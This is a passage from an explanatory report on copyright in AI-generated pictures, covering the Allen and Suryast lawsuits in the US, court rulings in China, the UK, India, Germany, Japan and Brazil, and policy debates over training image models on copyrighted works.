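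Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, the website of Thaler's legal team. Judge William J. Martinez does not appear to have ruled since. His ruling will probably be the first court decision to directly address how much human direction is enough to make someone an author, according to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a law firm's analysis in IP & Media Law Updates.

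### *Suryast v. Perlmutter*

Ankit Sahni gave an app called RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a sunset over a building, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* (1889), and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. The app returned the same view in swirling brushwork. The Copyright Office refused three times to register the result, *Suryast*, and Sahni's company sued in California on 8 May 2026.

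RAGHAV does not work like Midjourney. Sahni told the Office that it uses a variant of a style-transfer method that Google researchers published in 2017. In that method, a network turns the photograph into a set of feature maps, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. A second network looks at the painting and calculates a scale $\gamma_s$ and a shift $\beta_s$ for each map. The program then standardises each map $z$, using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies the painting's values:

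$$\tilde z = \gamma_s\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_s$$

The scale and shift are the same at every point of a given map. They change how strongly a pattern appears but carry no information about where Van Gogh put the moon or the cypress. The layout of the new picture comes from the photograph.

Sahni's claim may be stronger than Allen's, mainly because he started from his own photograph. In his complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026), he says the photograph determined the buildings, the sunset, the large area of sky and the position of each. The Review Board had found, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), that he did not control where those elements would go or whether they would appear at all. If RAGHAV, the AI tool he used, follows the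 published method, the Board was right about the colours and probably wrong about the placement.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the Office's later position. Its January 2025 report accepted that an artist who uses a generator to make her drawing realistic owns the copyright in the parts of her drawing that remain visible. It is not obvious why a photograph should get less protection. Allen could have registered his work by disclaiming the generated material, but the Board told Sahni that he could register only the photograph, as a separate work.

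IP & Media Law Updates asks what Sahni could disclaim, given that the photograph was his and he chose the style. The brushwork and the palette are a fairly good answer, since Sahni has said that RAGHAV chooses the brush strokes and the colours. In 2021 his application named RAGHAV as a co-author, and he told the Office that the app's contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. He later asked to remove RAGHAV as a co-author.

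His arguments don't fit together well either. In 2023 he argued that *Suryast* was not a derivative work, because it was not "substantially similar" to the photograph. He wanted the Office to treat the photograph as an early stage of *Suryast*, like a painter's sketch, and so weigh everything he had contributed to both. But his case now depends on the photograph's creative elements having survived into the final picture. The more of the photograph a viewer can still recognise, the harder it is for him to argue that the two are not similar.

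Sahni may need the registration less than it seems. Anyone who copies the stylised version also copies whatever protected expression from the photograph is still visible in it, so Sahni could register the photograph and sue on that. An illustrator could do the same by photographing a friend posed as Capitu and running the photograph through a style-transfer app. A competitor who reprinted the stylised picture would be copying her framing and lighting, though she might be unable to protect the painted effect that the app added.

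### What a victory in court would change

Both artists sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The judge works from the record the agency had and doesn't normally make the decision in its place. The Office argues that even if it loses, the court can order only "renewed consideration". It cites *Atari Games v. Oman* (1992), in which an appeals court sent Atari's application back to the Office for a second time. Even if Allen wins his lawsuit, the Office could therefore refuse his application a fourth time, with better reasons.

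Sahni alleges that the Office applied a blanket rule to any work involving a generator and did not engage with the facts of his case. If a judge ruled for him on that ground, the Office would have to reconsider and explain its decision. According to IP & Media Law Updates, this alone could give artists a path to registration that current policy seems to close. The ruling would not establish that Sahni is the author of *Suryast*, or that people generally own the pictures they prompt.

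A ruling that the Office has misunderstood the word "author" in the statute would matter much more. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. To avoid that question, the Office argues that the legal standard is long settled and that the only dispute is over applying it to one man's use of Midjourney, where judges still defer to the agency. Even a broad ruling from one of these two courts would not bind any other court until an appeals court took it up.

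The record in Allen's case closed in September 2023 and describes Midjourney as it was then, so a ruling against him would do little to settle whether an illustrator with better tools could be an author.

Under the statute, an applicant who is refused registration can still sue an infringer if the application was in proper form, and the court then has to address the copyright question itself. Allen has complained that the refusal left him with "no recourse against others" who copy his picture. He may have lost the option to sue by insisting on claiming the whole picture, which led the Office to find that his application was not in proper form. Sahni may still have that option, because the Office refused his application for lack of human authorship.

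### How far the comparison with photography goes

The leading case on photographs is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and the lithographic company sold 85,000 copies. The company argued that a photograph only reproduces the exact features of a person or object and so has no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted before taking the picture. The Court left open whether a photograph taken without that kind of preparation would qualify for copyright.

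Later courts answered that question generously. In 1968 a federal court in New York accepted copyright in Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the Kennedy assassination, citing his choice of camera, film, lens and place to stand. Zapruder had no influence over the event that made the film famous. Allen can fairly ask why a bystander with a camera is an author when a man who refined a scene over hundreds of attempts is not. The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk goes further, arguing that the law requires so little of human authors that it upholds the idea of human authorship only in name.

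The best response to Allen is that a photographer can hold copyright in a lucky photograph without owning what chance put in front of the lens. Allen relies on *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a case about Harney's photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a Boston church. Sony restaged the scene for a television film about the father, who had later abducted the girl. The court held that much of what the two pictures shared did not belong to Harney, including the pose, the clothes and the church against a bright blue sky.

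The same subtraction can be applied to Allen's picture. A street photograph without its subject still has the viewpoint, framing, exposure and moment that the photographer chose, and these affect the whole image. Allen's picture without what Midjourney supplied has a genre, a tone, a period and some description of its composition. As far as anyone can tell without seeing the prompts, those are mostly ideas.

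A photographer can look through the viewfinder and know roughly what she is about to record, because a camera turns the scene into an image by fixed optical rules. Allen saw each picture only after the software had finished it. He concedes in his motion that selecting one shell at the beach "may not make one the owner" of it, so he seems to accept that selection is not enough by itself.

This reply has weak spots, because photographers don't always see the picture first. Some leave a camera in a forest for a passing animal to trigger, and others shoot hundreds of frames in a burst and find the good one later. They are still authors, but they decided beforehand where to put the camera and what it would take in. Allen also cites a law review article according to which Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The Office calls this irrelevant because the Supreme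 Court never considered it. If it is true, it helps Allen a little, because in the leading case the Court would then have treated a man who directed others as the author. But an operator who exposes the plate on instruction resembles the printer in the map case, who carried out decisions that somebody else had already made.

The comparison with photography therefore supports only part of Allen's claim. It justifies giving rights to someone who decides how a picture is arranged, even if a machine does the rest and some of the result is luck, but not rights over every detail of the image, which photographers don't get either.

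### What finer control changes

In its 2026 filing, the Office goes through the decisions that made Sarony an author and says that nothing in Allen's account is equivalent. He did not claim, for instance, to have specified the number of people, the dresses, the background or the light sources. This works well against Allen, but it also gives other artists a list of what to do. Current tools let an illustrator make most of these decisions:

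| What Sarony decided | What Allen said he specified | Tool that lets an illustrator decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The sitter's pose | Nothing about individual poses | Pose guide, a stick figure that the generated person has to match |
| Costume, draperies and accessories | "Style/era", but not particular dresses | Reference picture of the garment, or a separate prompt for that region |
| Light and shade | Tone and use of colour, but not light sources | Her own shaded sketch as the starting picture |
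| Outline and arrangement | A description of the composition | Line drawing or depth map that fixes where things are |
| Facial expression | Nothing | Repeated editing of the face alone |

A pose guide gives the network another input. In the best-known version, ControlNet, released in 2023, the network estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c, p)$, where $p$ is an image of the pose, drawn as a stick figure. Its developers trained it on pictures paired with the poses of the people in them, so it learned to put an elbow where the stick figure has one. The prompt still describes the person, but the user chooses the position of the limbs before the software draws anything.

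When an illustrator supplies a sketch, the program compresses it into a grid, adds noise up to some middle level instead of starting from pure noise, and then removes the noise. At a low noise setting most of her lines survive, while at a high setting little may remain except rough blocks of light and dark. Under the Office's approach she owns whatever of her drawing a viewer can still make out, so the size of her claim can depend on the setting she chose. The setting itself doesn't add to her claim, since the Review Board told Sahni that choosing a single number for the strength of a style is too trivial to protect.

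More control doesn't necessarily mean more copyright, because some of the things a user controls are not protectable. A single pose is close to an idea, and a pose she picked from a library of ready-made stick figures is not hers. The effect of using a reference picture depends on who made it. If she drew it, her expression may carry over into the result. If it is one of Tenniel's drawings, she may use it freely but gains no rights in what comes from Tenniel. If it belongs to a living artist, she may infringe. In *Sarony* the pose counted as one of several choices that worked together, so an illustrator would do best to show a similar combination.

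Regional editing addresses another of the Office's objections to Allen's claim, that he had to accept or reject each picture as a whole and that his prompts did not build on one another. With inpainting, which Keirsey used for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, each edit starts from the result of the last one. The same is true of models that take edits in plain English, although with a request such as "make her look more suspicious" the software determines what suspicion looks like.

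Suppose the editor of the new *Dom Casmurro* wants a picture of Bentinho finding Capitu at the garden wall. She draws stick figures to set both poses, sketches the wall and how the afternoon light falls, supplies a photograph she took of a period dress, and reworks Capitu's face until she looks caught out. The editor has decided nearly everything on Sarony's list. By the Office's reasoning, she should be able to claim the arrangement and any of her drawing that still shows, though probably not the skin texture or the way the software painted the eyes. Her copyright would then protect her against a rival who reprinted the picture, but not against one who generated a different Capitu at a different wall.

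She should keep the sketches, the stick figures and, like Keirsey, a log of her edits.

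## How other countries treat AI-generated pictures

The log of edits could matter even more if the editor sold her book in China. Courts there have recognised copyright in pictures that people made with prompts and settings alone, but have rejected claims from people who could not show how they had worked. In China, the editor might therefore own the copyright in the unretouched portrait of Capitu, even if the U.S. Copyright Office is right and anyone in the United States may copy it.

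### *Li v. Liu*

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman and posted it on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Four days later Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that Xiaohongshu adds to downloaded pictures. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

Li repeated the process on video for the judges, so the judgment, Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), records it in unusual detail:

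1. Li downloaded a version of Stable Diffusion that somebody else had adapted to draw Asian faces, and a small add-on called "hanfugirl".
2. Li wrote a prompt that named the kind of picture, the woman's black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, the evening light, and the film and lens to imitate. A second, negative prompt listed things to avoid, and Li copied nearly all of it from an internet forum.
3. Li set 33 denoising steps, a height of 768 pixels, a guidance weight of 9 (the $w$ that pulls a picture towards its prompt) and a seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. This gave the first picture.
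4. Li changed the strength of the add-on to 0.75, which gave a second picture. Such an add-on stores corrections $\Delta W$ to the network's weights $W$, and the program uses $W + 0.75\,\Delta W$.
5. Li lowered the seed by one, from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and got a third picture.
6. Li added words for mood and pose, along with "masterpiece" and "best quality". The fourth picture was the one that Liu copied.

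The court accepted that the software had drawn essentially all the lines and colours. It still found the picture original, because Li had designed the figure through the prompts, set the layout through the parameters, and kept adjusting both after seeing the results. The court said that a more specific and distinctive description puts more of the user's own expression into the picture, and that judges have to decide this case by case.

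The judges also rejected the comparison with commissioned paintings. They said a painter, not the client, is normally the author of a commissioned painting because the painter has a will of his own and puts his own judgement into the work. A model has no will and is not a legal person, so they did not treat it as a rival author and saw the user as a person working with a tool. They also ruled out the model's developer, because it had no part in making the picture and its licence claimed no rights in the output.

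The Beijing court held that a person who uses an AI model to make a picture can be its author, although a client who commissions a painter is not. It based this on the purpose of copyright, which it saw as encouraging people to create, including with the newest tools. The U.S. Copyright Office does not accept that replacing the painter with an AI model makes the client an author.

The ruling's evidence of control is also weaker than it looks. Li showed in court that changing a prompt or a parameter changed the picture, and the judges concluded that the result was not mechanical. This proves that the picture depended on the settings, but not that Li could foresee how. The clearest example is the change of seed, which only produced another random variation.

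Li won the apology and 500 yuan, the statutory minimum. The court added that people who claim copyright in such pictures should label them clearly as AI-generated, which Li had done with a hashtag.

### Later Chinese rulings

In 2025 a second court, the Changshu People's Court, reached the same result on stronger facts. It protected a picture of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. The claimant, Lin, had made the picture with Midjourney and then refined it in Photoshop, according to a law firm's account, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

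Other claimants lost because they lacked proof. The Zhangjiagang People's Court in China refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. It wanted clear records of the process, showing that the user had made distinctive choices and changed the first output, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025). The claimant's appeal failed.

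The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, later ruled against a designer named Zhou over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had not kept the original prompts and offered a reconstruction made with the software's function for describing a picture in words. The court rejected the reconstruction, and an appeal court agreed.

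Li had also recreated a picture afterwards, but with settings that reproduced the one in dispute. A description that software derives from a finished picture shows only what the picture looks like. A publisher who wants rights in China should therefore save the prompt, the seed, the model version and the rejected results when making the picture. Mahlow and colleagues described Capitu's eyes, mouth and chin about as specifically as Li described the woman at dusk, so with such records they might well win in Beijing. A defendant in Liu's position could object that Machado wrote much of the description.

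The prompt itself may not be protected by copyright. The Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court dismissed a claim over copied Midjourney prompts because they were unordered lists of common artistic terms and expressed only ideas (China IP Law Update, *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court*, 2026). A user in China could therefore own the copyright in a picture but not in the prompt behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office, by contrast, accepts that a prompt may be protected as writing even though the picture is not.

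None of these judgments binds other Chinese courts. The Supreme People's Court left open whether copyright protects AI output in its first general guidance on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports that Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, said opinions had diverged widely during drafting. The drafters plan to guide lower courts with reference cases until they have more experience, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court's own newspaper, 人民法院报.

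### The United Kingdom and India

The UK has protected computer-made pictures by statute since 1988. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. The person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation" of the work counts as its author. Protection lasts 50 years.

The person who made the necessary arrangements for a picture from a general-purpose generator will usually be whoever typed the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The courts have not confirmed this. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the designer of a computer pool game had made the necessary arrangements for the images on screen, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. Stability AI could argue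 that it is in the designer's position. But an editor who describes a scene has a better claim than the player did, and Stability AI never decided to make a picture of Capitu.

Section 9(3) applies only to original works, and UK courts now define an original work as the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free choices and a personal touch. A picture with no human author seems unable to meet that test. The UK Government thinks a court would probably still give the section some effect, since Parliament plainly intended it to have one, but concedes that nobody knows what an original work without a human author would be.

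In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. In its consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it, although most responses came from the creative industries. The government also argued that the incentive had lost its purpose, since a generated picture now costs almost nothing to make. This is a good answer to the Beijing court, which used the same incentive to justify protection. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a note by the law firm RPC, calls removal likely, but only Parliament can repeal the section. Pictures that express a person's own creative choices would stay protected as ordinary works.

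India has a similar rule, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Its Copyright Office applied the rule in 2026 to *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that Stephen Thaler failed to register in the United States. Thaler named his system DABUS as the author and would not change the name on the form. The registrar refused the application only because DABUS is not a legal person. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the registrar also found that Thaler had caused the work to be created and that AI output can be original.

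This decision gives limited help to people who use image generators. The registrar credited Thaler with designing the system, choosing how to train it and supplying its inputs, whereas someone who runs Stable Diffusion has only supplied inputs. The registrar also called the author the "mastermind" of a work. An Indian court could apply that word to an editor with a detailed scene in mind, but it would have to go beyond this decision to do so.

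### The European Union and Japan

EU countries protect a work if it is its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that the author made free and creative choices and the result reflects their personality. In *Painer* (2011) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this test to a school portrait and said that a photographer can show a personal touch in the background, pose, lighting, framing and printing. Like the reasoning about Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde, the test requires a person who makes the choices. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a picture made from a prompt, so national courts have had to apply the test themselves.

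In 2023, a Prague court rejected a copyright claim over an AI-generated picture of hands signing a contract. The claimant could not prove that he had written the prompt, and the court added that the picture was not a work under copyright law because no natural person had created it.

In February 2026, the Munich Local Court ruled on a dispute over three logos that a man had made with an AI generator (*Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, 2026). He sued an acquaintance who had copied them onto his own website. The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after every cut. The court held that prompting can produce a protected work, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the result.

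None of the logos met that standard:

| Logo | What the claimant did | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a floating law book | Asked in two lines for something simple but unusual | No creative decision in the request |
| Envelope in front of a columned building | Wrote and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters | Mostly general wishes, and it left choices such as extra colours to the software |
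| Handshake with a bell | Chose one of four results, then asked for repeated changes | Corrections and open requests, such as making the bell "look more artistic" |

The third logo matters most for illustrators, because the claimant changed it step by step in plain English, the kind of editing that Allen's case leaves open. The Munich court looked at how each instruction shaped the image. The instruction to darken one hand and lighten the other was specific, but the change was too minor to outweigh what the software had already drawn. The editor who draws stick figures and a garden wall for *Dom Casmurro* would have a far stronger claim under this test than one who asks for a more suspicious face. Li's portrait would probably have failed it. The ruling comes from the lowest level of the German civil courts and does not bind other courts, but it carefully applies a test that all EU countries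 share.

Italy has since written a similar idea into law. A statute in force since October 2025 specifies that copyright protects works of human ingenuity, including those people create with the help of AI, as long as they result from the author's intellectual work.

Japanese copyright law defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings. In 2024 a committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance, not binding on courts, on how this definition applies to AI. Under the guidance, detailed instructions support a copyright claim if they contain creative expression, but a long prompt that only conveys ideas does not. The number of attempts is irrelevant in itself, though revising the prompt in response to each result can count. Choosing among finished pictures is not enough on its own. Copyright separately protects any part that a person creatively adds or alters.

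In November 2025 police in Chiba, near Tokyo, treated an AI-generated picture as protected by copyright when they referred a man to prosecutors for allegedly using it on a book cover without permission. Another person had made the picture with Stable Diffusion, reportedly entering more than 20,000 prompts. The referral is not a court ruling, and under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the content of those prompts would matter much more than their number.

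### Brazil

Brazil's copyright statute, Law 9,610 of 1998, defines the author as the natural person who creates a literary, artistic or scientific work. It protects "creations of the spirit" and excludes ideas. Companies can hold rights where the statute provides for it, but software cannot be an author. Brazil has no equivalent of the British rule that assigns an author to a computer-generated work.

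The definition settles Thaler's kind of claim. It is less clear about Mahlow and colleagues, who could argue that they are natural persons who used a tool to create the portrait of Capitu. No higher court in Brazil appears to have ruled on this. A judge could follow the Beijing court and give them credit for the description and the selection, or follow the Munich court and ask whether their choices dominate the picture. The second seems more likely to me, since the Brazilian statute also ties copyright to a personal creation. It would then matter that the group picked one of 300 results and that nobody had asked for the wave in the iris.

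Brazil's statute also protects collections whose selection or arrangement is an intellectual creation, so a publisher's carefully chosen sequence of pictures may qualify even if the pictures do not. Its rule on adaptations of public-domain works is similar to the US rule, so an illustrator who draws over the generated portrait could claim copyright in what she adds, without registering it.

Brazil's Congress has not settled the question either. In December 2024 the Senate passed a general AI bill, No. 2338 of 2023, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The copyright provisions in the Senate's version cover training but not ownership of generated pictures.

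### When an edition is sold abroad

The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with more than 180 member countries, requires each member to give foreign authors the rights it gives its own. The extent of protection depends on the law of the country where it is claimed, whether or not the work is protected at home. So if a rival copies the American editor's pictures in Shanghai, a Chinese court applies Chinese law, and the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal does not decide the case. Likewise, Li could not rely on the Beijing judgment in a suit against a publisher in Ohio.

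The treaty does not define an author, so a country that does not regard a prompted picture as a work has a good argument that it need not protect the picture. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a US federal appeals court held that the law of the country with the closest connection to a work determines who owns it, while US law determines whether somebody infringed it. A foreign claimant might cite this ruling to argue that a person who owns the copyright in a picture they prompted in Beijing also owns it in New York. But ownership matters only if a copyright exists, and the US statute protects only works of authorship.

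Suppose a Brazilian publisher made the unretouched portrait of Capitu in 2024 and sells the book in seven countries:

| Country | Likely position of the portrait | Usual term if protected |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Free to copy, in the Copyright Office's view | Life plus 70 years |
| China | Possibly protected, with good records | Life plus 50 years |
| United Kingdom | Possibly protected under section 9(3) | Until the end of 2074 |
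| India | Possibly protected, if prompting counts as causing the work | Life plus 60 years |
| Germany | Probably free | Life plus 70 years |
| Japan | Depends on how much expression the prompt contains | Life plus 70 years |
| Brazil | Probably free, but untested | Life plus 70 years |

The novel itself is free in all seven.

On the Copyright Office's view, a rival could lawfully print the portrait in the United States but still infringe copyright by shipping the books to London. UK law forbids importing an article for business if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. A foreign-made copy counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. An online shop therefore has to check the pictures' copyright status in each country it sells to. If the Brazilian publisher sues in the United States, it doesn't have to register the copyright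 first, because that requirement applies only to US works and the book was first published in Brazil. It would still have to show that a person was the author of the picture.

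## The policy arguments for and against training on copyrighted pictures

Stable Diffusion XL could draw Capitu's eyes only because Stability AI had trained it on a very large number of other people's pictures, which the company has never listed. Lawmakers still have to decide whether developers should need permission to train models on such pictures, regardless of who owns the portrait. Courts are working out what existing law requires, but even if they all agreed, people would still argue about what the rules should be.

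Supporters of broad training think developers should be free to train on any picture that is lawfully online. Opponents think developers should use only pictures that are out of copyright or whose owners have agreed. The UK Government reports that 81% of respondents to its consultation wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, while 3% backed a copyright exception that owners could opt out of. These figures don't measure public opinion, since most responses came from the creative industries and many repeated template letters.

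### What a model keeps

During training, each picture slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but the model does not normally store the picture itself. Google told the UK consultation that generative models are networks of "learned relationships" and not databases. This is plausible given the size of the models and their training sets. The main network in Stable Diffusion XL has about 2.6 billion weights, and LAION-5B lists 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the web. A network of that size trained on the whole list would have less than one weight for every two pictures.

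Copyright has also never protected ideas, styles or techniques. An art student may learn a living illustrator's way of inking trees without permission, and supporters of broad training think a developer who finds such patterns with software is doing the same thing faster. They argue that the copies the developer makes during training harm the illustrator no more than the student's sketchbook does, because nobody looks at them.

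A model has an average of half a weight per training picture, but it can still memorise things that appear often. The UK Government gives the example of a cartoon mouse. A developer can delete identical copies of a picture, but the same mouse appears in many different pictures, and the model may learn to reproduce it accurately. The risk is higher with small, repetitive collections, so a model trained only on public-domain pictures may well memorise more than one trained on a broader collection. But it would be more likely to reproduce Tenniel's Alice, which any publisher may print, than Disney's.

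Opponents also reject the comparison with a student. A student who learns an illustrator's technique becomes one more illustrator after years of practice and has to charge enough to live on, while a model can supply the same technique to millions of people at once for almost nothing. Supporters can reply that copyright never protected anyone from competitors who learned from them, and that cheap competition usually helps buyers. The point about patterns is therefore a good answer to an illustrator who says the model contains her drawings, but a weak one to an illustrator who says it is taking away her jobs, because the patterns allow it to compete with her.

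### Whether developers could ask everyone

If finding and contacting each owner took one minute, asking permission for all 5.85 billion pictures on the LAION list would take one person about 54,000 years of full-time work. In practice it would take far longer, because there is no standard way to look up who owns a picture online and what permission it needs, according to the UK government's economic assessment of the options, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Requiring individual permission would effectively ban collections of this size.

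The payments would also be tiny. If a developer divided $100 million equally among the pictures, each would earn less than two cents, and an illustrator with 500 pictures on the list would get about $8.50. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for British creators, wants licensing but told the UK consultation that individual payments would be very small.

Opponents of broad training answer that developers don't have to write to every illustrator, because stock libraries already hold the rights to pictures in bulk. *F Lite* describes a model that the image library Freepik trained in 2025 on 80 million pictures from its own stock, whereas such models usually train on more than a billion. Divided among 80 million pictures, the same $100 million would come to $1.25 each, or $625 for the illustrator with 500, and these payments would shrink if the developer used more pictures.

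Another possibility is collective licensing, in which a society grants licences on its members' behalf and divides the money among them. About 81% of the 13,574 members who answered a survey by a British writers' collecting society would welcome this, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. But in a survey by the UK's Association of Photographers, 89.9% said they were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). A voluntary scheme would lose most of their pictures. A compulsory one, such as the blanket licence that an Indian government paper proposed in December 2025, would pay them but take away their right to refuse. People who argue for licensing on grounds of consent have to accept that many owners will say no and that the models may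 be worse as a result.

### What old books and drawings leave out

OpenAI made the best-known argument against training only on public-domain works in December 2023, when a House of Lords committee asked about options for building language models without copyrighted data. In its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), OpenAI called it "impossible" to build the leading models of the day without copyrighted works, because copyright covers almost everything people write, draw or photograph. Training only on books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment", it wrote, but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

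Even if this is right, it does not show that developers cannot ask for permission. A licensed picture is still copyrighted material, and OpenAI said in the same answer that it licenses some of its data and had made a deal with the Associated Press. The company argues against training on the public domain alone, and it makes the public domain sound older than it is. Much of what the US government publishes has no US copyright, and many people release new photographs under CC0.

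*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented public-domain collection for training image generators. Spawning, a company that builds tools for artists to control how developers use their work, collected about 38 million pictures that their sources had marked as public domain or CC0. Of these, 23.1 million came from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons, and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. The company removed scans of plain text, duplicates and the less attractive half, which left 12.4 million.

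The collection still has large gaps. Jordan Meyer, who led the work, says in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* that it contained about 10 pictures of corgis, so a model trained on it could not draw one. He cites research suggesting that a model needs around 600 pictures to learn a new subject thoroughly. This supports OpenAI's argument, but how much it matters depends on the user. A publisher of *Dom Casmurro* needs long skirts, oil lamps and carriages, which are common in old pictures, and has little use for corgis or neon signs. How artists of the time drew people is a greater worry for that publisher.

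#### Levendowski's argument about prejudice

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argues in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that copyright pushes developers towards prejudiced material. Most recent works are legally risky to copy, so developers use what she calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, and their models pick up its biases. Her main example is a set of 1.6 million emails by employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Researchers trained many systems on the emails because regulators had put them online.

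Levendowski thinks the public domain has the same fault. When she wrote, most of it dated from before 1923, when the literary canon was "wealthier, whiter, and more Western" than it is today. An assistant trained only on such books would have seen "queer" as an insult but never as a name that people chose for themselves. Adding openly licensed works such as Wikipedia doesn't solve the problem, since women made up only 8.5% of its editors in a 2011 survey. She concludes that fair use, the US defence for some unlicensed copying, should let developers add copyrighted works to balance the old ones.

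Her examples are mostly about text, but nineteenth-century book illustration may fit the argument better. George Cruikshank drew Fagin in *Oliver Twist* as an antisemitic caricature. E. W. Kemble used a white boy as the model for all the characters in *Huckleberry Finn*, including Jim, the man escaping slavery. In the 1860s Christiano Junior photographed enslaved people in Rio de Janeiro and sold the portraits as souvenirs of Black "types". All of these pictures are in the public domain.

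One of the main characters in *O Cortiço*, which the Brazilian study also illustrated, is Bertoleza, an enslaved Black woman. A developer who trained only on nineteenth-century pictures would have plenty of accurate examples of her clothing, but the model would learn to draw her face from pictures made largely by white men for white buyers. Modern CC0 photographs help with the face, but few show people in the right clothes.

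Meyer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their collection over-represents the West and older material, and that it very likely still contains offensive images. Their searches for nudity and a list of ethnic slurs together flagged fewer than 0.05% of the 38 million pictures, but a caricature with a polite title could easily be missed. Another AI model wrote the captions from the pictures alone, so a caption may not indicate that a drawing is from 1885 or was meant to mock.

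The weak point in Levendowski's argument is her remedy, training on copyrighted works to reduce bias. *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response by the machine-learning company Fast Forward Labs to an earlier version of her paper, accepts her legal analysis but finds no reason to think that recent textbooks are less biased than Wikipedia. Levendowski also grants that copyrighted works aren't free of bias. The Brazilian pictures support this objection. Stability AI did not train Stable Diffusion XL only on old pictures, yet all of its pictures of Aurélia showed her as white. This doesn't show that a model trained only on public-domain works would do as well, and it might do worse on Bertoleza.

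A developer could also pay for the missing pictures. If 600 pictures are enough to teach a model a subject, commissioning them from Black Brazilian illustrators at $100 each would cost $60,000. Levendowski would reply that only rich companies can do this for every gap. She is probably right about a general-purpose model, which has thousands of gaps, but a model that illustrates nineteenth-century novels has far fewer.

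### Consent and lost commissions

Spawning used its collection to train Public Diffusion, an image model that it was testing with a small group of artists when it published the interview. Meyer's own reason for building it was that he did not want to make commercial pictures that compete with people who were in the training data "against their will". He also says that most art school students want nothing to do with generative AI, but about a fifth want to learn it because they expect to need it at work. Spawning wanted a model that cautious artists could use without legal or ethical doubts.

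British artists' organisations make the same complaint about competition. In January 2026 the Association of Illustrators and four other groups published a report based on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the association's chief executive, Rachel Hill, said that AI pushes creators "into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". The groups asked for consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and payment.

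A third of the illustrators reported losing commissions to AI, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026), and 58% of the photographers in the survey reported by PetaPixel had lost work. Illustrators usually know when they are losing commissions, but clients don't always explain why, and people who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey. The claim that 99% of creators have had their work scraped is weaker. In an artists' collecting society survey cited in the UK government's economic assessment, 22% could tell that their work had been used and 63% were unsure. The 99% must include many people who suspect scraping but cannot check.

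Creative workers can value AI and still object to training it on artists' work without consent. Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), a company survey, places 41% of creative workers in a "pragmatic middle". Of these, 86% say AI has been good for their work overall, and 92% think nobody should train it on artists' work without consent. Adobe has an interest in the 92% figure because it sells an image generator that it promotes as trained on licensed and public-domain material.

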